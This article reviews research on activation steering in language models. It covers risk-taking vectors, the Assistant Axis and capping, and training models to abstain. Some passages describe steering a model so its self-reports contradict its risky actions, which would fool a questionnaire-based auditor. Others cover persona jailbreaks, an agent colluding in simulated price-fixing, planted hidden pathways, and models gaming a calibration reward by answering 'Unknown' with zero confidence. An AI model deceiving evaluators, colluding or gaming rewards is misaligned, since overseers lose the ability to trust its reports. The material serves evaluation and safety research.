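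The description vectors had no effect on the games at any strength tested, from half to eight times the standard. Where the researchers recorded the activations doesn't seem to explain the result either. They took most description vectors from neutral text and the other vectors from the moment of decision in a game, which could have given those an advantage. But the methods ranked in a similar order when the researchers put the same texts into the prompt instead of steering.

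### Did any vector change a taste for risk?

The instruction vectors seem to be an exception because they changed both words and actions. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that these vectors partly represented something simpler, such as choosing a large number. They built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including words for quantities and the format of the answer, and removed these directions from the vectors. The vectors then kept about two thirds of their effect on the questionnaires but only 32% of their effect on the games, which was no longer distinguishable from the effect of random vectors.

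This correction may remove too much. In both games, a larger number is the riskier choice, so a direction for large numbers could include part of a real preference for risk. A game in which the risky option is sometimes the smaller number would separate a preference for risk from a preference for large numbers.

The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same correction, so they contain more than a preference for large numbers. But they don't seem to represent a general taste for risk, since a vector built from one game had only 7% as much effect on the other. It may represent how favourable a round of its own game looks, since the model turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards. People show a milder form of the same pattern. A large study cited by Kocielnik and colleagues found that people's answers agree across questionnaires about risk, but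 their choices in different risk tasks are only weakly related to each other and to those answers.

Vectors that changed how the model played the games were also nearly perpendicular to those that changed its questionnaire answers. Removing the component that one kind shared with the other left 92% to 102% of its effect. The effects fell much further when the researchers ablated directions from the activations at every layer, instead of removing them from the vector beforehand. So later layers may use some of the same computations for both, if only to produce a number as an answer.

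### Making words and actions agree or disagree

Because the two kinds of vector are nearly independent, researchers can combine them. Let B be a unit vector that changes choices and S one that changes self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues used

combined vector = (1 − β)B + βS or (1 − β)B − βS, scaled to length one,

where β is the share of the questionnaire vector, from 0.3 to 0.7. If B is (1, 0), S is (0, 1) and β is 0.5, the combined vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first should make the model both take more risks and describe itself as a risk-taker. The second should make it take more risks while describing itself as cautious.

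With the plus sign, words and actions moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall and at least 69% in every model. These figures count only the direction of the two shifts, not their size, so two unrelated shifts would disagree half the time. Both results are clearly above 50%, and they are roughly what we would expect if the effects of the two vectors simply add up.

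Making a model's words and actions disagree was somewhat harder than making them agree. The difference was absent in Qwen and largest in Ministral, at 29 percentage points. Some vectors for choices also slightly changed self-descriptions in the same direction, and disagreement was rarer where this side effect was stronger. Increasing the questionnaire vector's share overcame the side effect but weakened the effect on the games.

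An auditor who relied on a questionnaire could therefore pass a model that had become more reckless. Only someone with access to the model's activations could cause this by steering. Training may connect a model's words and actions more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues point to earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices later described themselves as risk-seeking.

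### The Assistant Axis

Steering can also change which character a model plays, and here the effects on actions are much clearer. Lu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions. They used a language model to identify the replies that were in character, then averaged the activations over those replies to get a vector for each role.

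In all three models, the main line of variation between roles ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The model's ordinary assistant character was close to the second end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the *Assistant Axis* as

average activation of the ordinary assistant − average of the vectors for roles fully played.

Steering models away from the assistant persona changed what they said they were. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, it normally answered that it was a language model. When it was steered away, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over a decade of experience in software. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

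Steering also changed whether the models helped with harmful requests. The researchers used *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get round a model's refusals) that assigned the model a character likely to comply. These produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering towards the assistant made such replies much rarer. Instead of refusing, the models mostly redirected the conversation to something harmless.

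One of the failed methods in the risk study also averaged activations over a model's replies in character, so building a vector this way is not enough to change a model's actions. The axis may work better against these jailbreaks because they depend on the model accepting a character, while choosing cards doesn't.

### Drifting from the assistant, and capping the drift

A model can also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about programming and writing, but drifted well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

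Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Practical requests could bring a model back to its usual range. In one example, a series of ordinary how-to questions did this after Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of inside information. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

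A model tends to give more harmful replies when it plays a role far from the assistant, but distance alone doesn't determine how harmful its replies are. Across many roles, the model's position relative to the assistant in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

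In one long conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening an AI, and Qwen told them they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a simulated user became isolated and expressed suicidal thoughts, which Llama failed to recognise as an emergency. The researchers replayed both conversations with capping, which stops the activations from falling below a set minimum along the axis. Qwen then hedged its claims, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays kept the user's messages the same, so they don't show how a real conversation would have continued.

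Capping reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At that rate, a model that had given harmful replies to 65% to 89% of these prompts would still do so for 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using results from these same tests, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

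The original experiments used only English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* repeats the procedure for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages, including English. The cosine between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.97. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the English floor, so capping would raise it, most of all in languages with little text on the web.

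The English direction transfers to other languages better than the English floor does. On jailbreaks in nine languages, steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. The study measured where ordinary activations lie but didn't test how an English floor affects the replies. The floor might damage them, or it might make them safer in languages where the model is easier to jailbreak.

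### Testing caution by questionnaire

A model's answers to a questionnaire can predict its behaviour if the questions are specific. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers to detailed questions about a task predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, provided that the questions and the task were in the same session. A Big Five questionnaire did about ten times worse. In separate sessions, answers about honesty still predicted behaviour, but answers about sycophancy did not. A separate session is the stricter test because, within a single session, a model may act consistently with what it has just written.

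General questionnaires can be very inaccurate about a model's behaviour even without steering. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), models' self-descriptions differed from their behaviour in concrete scenarios by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of the comparisons. The largest gap was for acting rashly under strong emotion, where the self-descriptions often overstated the models' impulsiveness. Questionnaires can therefore understate a model's caution as well as overstate it.

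A steering vector may also share content with the questionnaire used to test it. A vector built from descriptions of careful people will probably make a model agree with statements about being careful, even if it doesn't change how the model acts. A test of caution should therefore measure decisions in at least two tasks, include random vectors for comparison, and vary whether the cautious option is the larger or the smaller number. For a model that works with files, the most direct test is to give it disposable files and count how many it deletes without asking.

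## Does a successful intervention show that the model has the state it is named after?

Most of the evidence so far comes from adding a direction built from examples of a state, such as confidence or fear, to a model's activations. When the model then behaves more as if it were in that state, researchers conclude that it has an internal variable for the state and that this variable governs the behaviour.

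A successful intervention shows that the direction gives some control over the behaviour, but concluding that the model has the named state requires four further conditions. The direction must represent that state rather than something that accompanies it, and a larger value must mean more of the state. The steered activation must also act through the same mechanism as a natural one, and later layers must use it as a value of that state. The behaviour can change as intended even when one or more of these conditions fail.

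### A difference between the examples may not drive the behaviour

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank in a simulated market based on a real price-fixing case. Over about 40,000 tokens, another bank, UBS, repeatedly asked for help pushing the price up or down. Margolin scored six requests per run by whether the model then traded in the direction UBS wanted. It did so 5% of the time when UBS worded its messages neutrally and 25% of the time when UBS stressed the losses that both banks faced.

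To find the state behind this effect, Margolin took the activation after a loss-framed request and subtracted the activation after the neutral version at the same moment. Before the test, Margolin predicted in writing that adding this direction would make the model more likely to go along with UBS, and that subtracting it in loss-framed runs would make the model less likely to do so. Instead, compared with random directions, adding it lowered the probability of a trade in UBS's favour by 6.4 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 9.2 points. Without the written prediction, it would have been easy to explain the first result by saying that a sense of loss makes the model wary.

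A second direction did work as expected. Margolin built it from the agents' own decisions, by subtracting the average activation when they declined from the average when they went along. Adding it raised the probability by 14.0 points more than adding random directions did. However, a direction built from decisions may represent the decision itself rather than a state that leads to it, which was also a problem with steering confidence. The comparison with random directions was also uneven. One number in the activation is far larger than the rest, and in half of the tests it made up most of Margolin's direction, though the difference it carried was mostly noise. The random directions therefore pushed the other numbers about three times harder. Margolin later removed that number and steered the model towards declining. The rate of going along fell from 39% to 29% on one date's requests and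 from 51% to 45% on another's. With a random push, the rates were 38% and 49%.

The loss direction probably failed because the framing works mainly through the whole conversation, and a vector computed from one message would miss most of that effect. Framing only the latest request raised the probability that the model went along with it from 18.3% to between 24.6% and 29.7%, depending on the frame. When only the earlier conversation was framed, the probability averaged 40.7%.

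Even the sign of an effect can depend on how long the steering lasts. Margolin built another vector from lists of phrases about loss, such as "Nothing left". When it was active for a single request, the model agreed to trigger a client's stop-loss order (a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level) in 9 of 10 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without steering. When the same vector was active throughout five runs, the model refused all 30 requests. Margolin suggests that early refusals stayed in the conversation and shaped the later ones. These are small samples from one model, but each experiment, reported alone, would have supported the opposite conclusion about whether the loss vector makes the agent collude.

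### How much of the effect belongs to the property?

A direction can outperform random directions even when most of its effect comes from something other than the property it is named after. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the cue.

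Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that represented which option the expert had named. In the strongest case, the recovered directions predicted the cue very well (R² = 0.95), and editing activations along them while the model explained itself had a clearly larger effect than random directions with matching geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted the direction again with the same procedure, the result had 61% to 76% of the original effect. The part that one can credit to the cue is

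specific effect = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled one,

which here leaves only 24% to 39%. As with the shuffled labels in the second section, a scrambled direction may resemble the real one, so the true share could be higher. Eftekharizadeh's conclusion is suitably limited. A failed control means that the experiment has not established the claim, since the model may use the cue through some route that nobody tested.

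A specific effect doesn't identify a unique direction either. Suppose later layers use only the first of two numbers in the activation. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, the change in the model's output is roughly J v, where v is the steering vector and J is the matrix of sensitivities of the output to each number in the activation. Adding any vector v₀ for which J v₀ = 0 leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

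The experiments are less persuasive than the proof. In one, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector changed little, but that would also happen if most random directions have very little effect. In another, two sentiment vectors had similar effects despite pointing partly in opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54), but this could be because neither had much effect.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the sparse-autoencoder features for the same concepts in a small Gemma model. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time. The vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour most and were nearly perpendicular to the matching features. The mismatch could be due to the features as much as the vectors, since an autoencoder's dictionary is only one way of dividing up the activations.

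### Does a stronger push mean more of the state?

If a direction measures a state, pushing further along it should produce more of that state. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from writing in capitals to deception to imitating Marie Curie. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. As the push grew, most traits became more visible, peaked, and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout.

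Very strong steering ruins the text, and ruined text expresses no trait, so the fall after the peak doesn't by itself refute the idea of a variable. But the damage also makes some successes hard to interpret. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, and a model that no longer responds to the question may make things up without any internal tendency to hallucinate.

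The evidence is mixed on whether the examples alone can predict which vectors will work. Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples had no relation to success across the 50 behaviours (r = −0.045, p = 0.756), but *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that behaviours with better-separated activations are easier to steer. The two results may not measure the same thing, because Bas and Novak describe their separation sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes as a difference in trait scores. Average results also hide differences between inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for every behaviour it tested, the same vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs.

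*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more drastic counterexample. It starts from two principles in a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. *Intensity as scaling* means that a feature is present more strongly or more certainly when its vector is longer. *Composition as addition* means that when two features occur together, the activation contains the sum of their vectors.

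To test the first principle, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector together with four strengths. The training raised the probability of the wanted replies while limiting other changes to the model's predictions. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. To test the second principle, Hewitt trained two vectors that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

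It is easy to see how a network could do this, because its neurons have thresholds. Let x be the strength of a vector, and suppose three neurons together compute

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3).

The result is 1 at x = 2 but 0 at x = 1, 3 and 4, so these neurons respond to one strength of the vector but not to twice that strength. Other groups of neurons could respond to other strengths of the same vector. If a second vector is added at strength y, a neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 0 when either vector is added alone at strength 1, and 1 when both are added at that strength.

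Hewitt's vectors therefore refute both principles as general rules about directions. They don't show that any particular direction, such as one for confidence, behaves this way, and Hewitt accepts that the model may use some directions linearly. In practice, a result at one strength is weak evidence about the effect at another, untested strength.

### Do vectors made to misbehave count?

An obvious objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, which can produce internal states that the model never enters in normal use. The vectors may therefore reveal little about the directions the model relies on. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call difference-in-means vectors or autoencoder features more natural. An average over thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better with less damage. Hewitt challenges anyone who disagrees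 to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, offer the best evidence on both sides of this question. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt tested and became active only when an intervention pushed later layers outside their usual range. Liu and Chen then used gradient descent to learn a direction along which to swap information between two prompts, such as one about a king and one about a queen, so that the model's next word changes from "he" to "she". When the planted pathways were visible as unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect through those pathways, even though the model's normal pathway was available.

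That supports the reply to Hewitt, since an optimised vector can succeed through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. But nobody had planted anything in Hewitt's models. When Liu and Chen tested unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar task, but only when the search was barred from using the directions that carry the real signal. Their check would also miss a mechanism that keeps each neuron within its usual range but relies on a new combination of values.

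They also tried the most obvious definition of "natural", closeness to activations that occur on ordinary prompts. This failed because, on the "he" or "she" task, successes through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. A more promising definition is based on the intervention's effects on later neurons. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding these neurons within the range they have when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This usually identified the false successes when they were detectable in single neurons, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00, but it was unreliable when they were not.

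Averaged vectors also often push a model outside its normal states, although the reply assumes they don't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations away from those that occur naturally, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that change the mechanism. Anthropic's autoencoder feature for unsafe code reversed its effect as the push grew stronger, though nobody had trained it to do so. So the objection to Hewitt is a fair defence of the model's own directions, but a weak defence of steering experiments that use averages.

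### Does the model compute from the altered state?

Varying the instruction that follows an intervention shows whether the intervention changed the state or only made a particular answer more likely. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 5, and a researcher changes the total to 6 in its activations. The model should then output 12 if the next instruction is to double the total, and 7 if it is to add one. A vector that only made "12" more likely would produce 12 in both cases.

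Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations at the token where the model had written it, but left the written token unchanged. They counted only cases where the original and altered states would lead to different next states.

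In the two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the altered bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another run in which the bit had the altered value but a different move came next. The model mostly applied the current move to the new value rather than repeating the other run's continuation. This is strong evidence for an internal variable in the full sense, although these models had been trained to write the variable down.

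The same researchers then examined ordinary steering with *function vectors*, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads. On one version of the state-tracking task, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit, so the two interventions would have looked similar from behaviour alone. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the bit.

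They also tested whether steering recreates the state a model reaches naturally. Llama 3.1 8B saw ten English words with Spanish translations, either correctly paired or shuffled, followed by a new word. Qwen2.5 7B saw similar prompts with present and past tenses. The researchers used the function vector to try to restore the task on the shuffled prompts. The table gives the resulting gain for the right answer as a share of the gain from copying in the activations from the correctly paired prompt at every later layer.

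| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Vector for a different task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural size, it did almost nothing. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one, so the effect was hardly specific to the task. Only the right vector worked in Llama.

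The model may still have a state for the task, even though copying the natural activation at a single layer also failed. The earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples, and later layers could read them again. The state may also be spread over several layers or tokens. But in these two cases, the results do rule out that steering worked by restoring the activation the model would naturally have had at that point. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there. Other vectors may be much closer to natural size. The strengths given earlier for confidence and emotion are shares of the activation's whole length, which doesn't show how they compare with the changes that occur when a model becomes less confident by itself.

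### Tests for a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often treated a successful intervention as support for a particular explanation. Lin and Liu ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. The experiments above suggest the following tests for a claim that a model has a given internal state.

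| Test | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Fix the expected sign, the layer and the strength in advance | An explanation fitted to the result |
| Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled labels, and compare edits of equal actual size | An effect of the procedure and not of the property |
| Steer within the range that the variable covers naturally | An effect that appears only far outside it |
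| Hold later neurons within their natural range | A route that the model doesn't normally use |
| Remove the state on prompts where it arises by itself | A direction that can drive the behaviour but usually doesn't |
| Keep the edit and change what the state should lead to | A push towards one fixed response |

The actual size of the edits needs to be checked even when the vectors have equal length, because Eftekharizadeh found that it was imbalanced in the one result that passed the scrambled-label control. Reading the variable again after steering cannot replace any of these tests. After the agent was steered towards declining, Margolin's readout no longer flagged it as likely to collude, but the agent still sold in at least 94% of replies under the loss and blame vectors.

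The last test in the table is the most demanding, and it could settle the doubt about confidence steering in Gemma. Researchers could steer the model toward low confidence and give it a reversed rule, such as to attempt the questions it is unsure about and pass the ones it is sure about to someone else. The model should then attempt more questions if the vector lowers its confidence, but fewer, as it did under the ordinary rule, if the vector only makes it more willing to abstain. The experiment would need a model that follows the reversed rule reliably without steering, and Gemma 3 had trouble even with a plain threshold.

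## How does steering compare with training a model to know when to abstain?

Training can teach a model which questions to leave unanswered, whereas steering with the same vector on every question mostly changes how many it answers. However, some training runs only made a model abstain more, and steering made one large model's confidence more useful for decisions. Only one study seems to have tried both methods on the same models, and it measured confidence rather than abstention.

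### Why models guess, and what a penalty changes

Many tests, and much of training, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that such scoring rewards unwarranted guesses.

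A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

This is more than the 0 for abstaining when

q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with λ = 3 and 90% with λ = 9. The usual scoring has λ = 0, so any chance of being right is enough.

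An earlier paper by the same group, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes that tests state the threshold in their instructions. But stating a penalty may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The four models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment responded to a threshold in the prompt, but none followed it exactly.

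### Rewarding abstention

A common form of reinforcement learning samples several replies to the same question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose one reply is wrong and another abstains. If both earn the same reward, training does not favour one over the other. If the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, abstaining becomes more probable.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which put the threshold for answering at 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

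| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Rewarding only right answers produced the most right answers, but the model almost stopped abstaining. TruthRL produced 3.7 fewer right answers per 100 questions than that model, and 20.1 fewer wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also tested the models without documents. Their results can be roughly compared with those of Ji and colleagues, who steered two of the same models on similar questions. On the Natural Questions set, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.8%. Steering the same model avoided 6.7 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 2.1 right ones. The two methods were closer in Qwen2.5 7B, where TruthRL avoided about eight wrong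 answers for each right one lost and steering avoided about six. The prompts, question sets and grading all differed, and training can add new right answers that offset the loss of old ones in these totals.

Training a model to imitate examples of abstention can also teach it to abstain, but it can make the model abstain too often. For comparison with TruthRL, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the target answer to "I don't know" if every sample was wrong, and fine-tuned Llama on the result. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, this model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the original model solved 83.0%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

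Mohamadi and colleagues used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, training a separate model for each value of the penalty λ. These are the results for Qwen3.5 4B on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark.

| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first abstentions prevent more wrong answers than right ones. Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses one right answer per 100 problems and avoids five wrong ones. Raising it further to 10 loses another 25 right answers and avoids only three or four more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a mistake is at least about seven times as bad as a right answer is good.

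A penalty can also make a model give up altogether. In a smaller model trained on logic puzzles, λ = 20 led to abstention on everything. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, saw the same in Granite 3.3 2B on multiple-choice medical questions. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward r for abstaining, so answering pays when

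q > (1 + r)/2.

Granite originally got 46.8% of the questions right. With r = 0 the threshold is 50%, and the model abstained on 78% of questions. With r = 0.3 the threshold is 65%, and it abstained on all of them. Abstaining on everything would earn Granite the most reward if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because every answer would then seem to have about a 47% chance of being right, which is below both thresholds. Qwen3 4B, which originally got 67.5% right, still answered 58% of questions with r = 0.3 and got 82% of those right. The test sets had only about 100 questions.

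### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can instead train a model to state its confidence and let a rule outside the model decide whether to show the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (c − y)².

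The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecast error. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.6, it earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. If it overstates its confidence as 0.95, it earns 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong, which lowers the average to about 0.24.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its average score is p². This score rises with p, so the scoring also favours the answer most likely to be right.

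Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer with certainty. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other data | AUROC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
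| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement in AUROC carried over almost completely to new data, but much of the improvement in calibration did not.

Too much weight on the confidence term can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. If the term counts double, a model that reports its confidence honestly scores p − 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is its chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%. With a 30% chance of being right, the model would average −0.12, but it could score 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

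Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that models do exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA. With the double weight, accuracy on hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% when only right answers earned a reward. On easy questions it was 53.0%, compared with 62.7%. The double weight reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but made little difference on another. With the single weight used in RLCR, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of ordinary training.

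Some of the models that exploited the reward answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They would look cautious and well calibrated, even though they no longer answered questions they could sometimes get right. Training can therefore make a model seem cautious when it is only less useful, as steering can when it damages the model.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Models trained with them generally erred in the direction that was penalised less. A developer can therefore choose which way a model errs, as they can with the sign of a steering vector, but they have to choose before training.

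### A threshold that the user can set

Steering strength can be changed at any time, while Reinforced Hesitation needs a new model for each penalty. Researchers have therefore tried to train one model that follows whatever threshold the prompt states. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on random thresholds, but the thresholds had almost no effect on its behaviour. A single model trained by Mohamadi and colleagues did slightly better, changing its abstention rate by 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models.

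*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that a routine step in training erases the threshold. The usual method subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half of the replies abstain, earning 0, and half are wrong, earning −1 at a threshold of 50% or −9 at 90%. Before the division, the rewards are 0.5 above or below the average at the 50% threshold and 4.5 above or below it at 90%. The division turns both differences into 1, so the model gets the same signal whichever threshold the prompt states. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so this happened nearly all the time.

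The new method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so RLEC also gradually shrinks all three rewards by the same factor at high thresholds, which leaves the threshold unchanged. In a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

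The model still missed the 90% target, and it did much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, where it got under 5% right when it had to answer every question, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average. In a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC kept closer to its targets than RLCR with an outside cutoff and scored better overall, but RLCR scored better in the smaller model. RLEC shows that a trained model can have a setting that users adjust in plain words, without access to activations.

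### Ambiguity directions, with steering and fine-tuning side by side

A question with two meanings should lower a model's confidence in any single answer. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions that represent ambiguity and used them for both steering and training.

They built the directions from 907 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is ambiguous, such as "John and Anna are married", and the other makes one meaning explicit, for example by adding "to each other". The difference in means gave one direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity. They chose a layer by asking the model whether each sentence was ambiguous and looking for where steering changed its answer more on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones.

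They tested the steering on seven models, adding a vector at that layer over the last few tokens of the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, a strength of 200% of the typical activation length did best in validation on all three test sets. This was far more than in the confidence experiment on Gemma.

The training method, DART, builds on *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. DART adds a penalty for changing the activations in unrelated ways:

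loss = (1 − w) × ordinary training loss + w × (length of the change outside the ambiguity directions)²,

where w is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose activations had three numbers and the ambiguity directions covered the first two. Changing an activation by (2, 1, 0) would incur no penalty, while changing it by (0, 0, 1) would add w to the loss. When the model already favours the right answer, DART thus pushes it to make any further changes along the ambiguity directions. It discourages other changes without ruling them out.

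Nikas and colleagues used three main measures. The first, in the first column of the table, is a version of ECE that needs no bins. *Decision utility* (AUC-EURO in the paper) measures how useful the confidence is for deciding when to trust an answer, relative to a decision-maker who always knows when to trust it. F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open questions that includes many ambiguous ones.

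| Method | Calibration error | Decision utility | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
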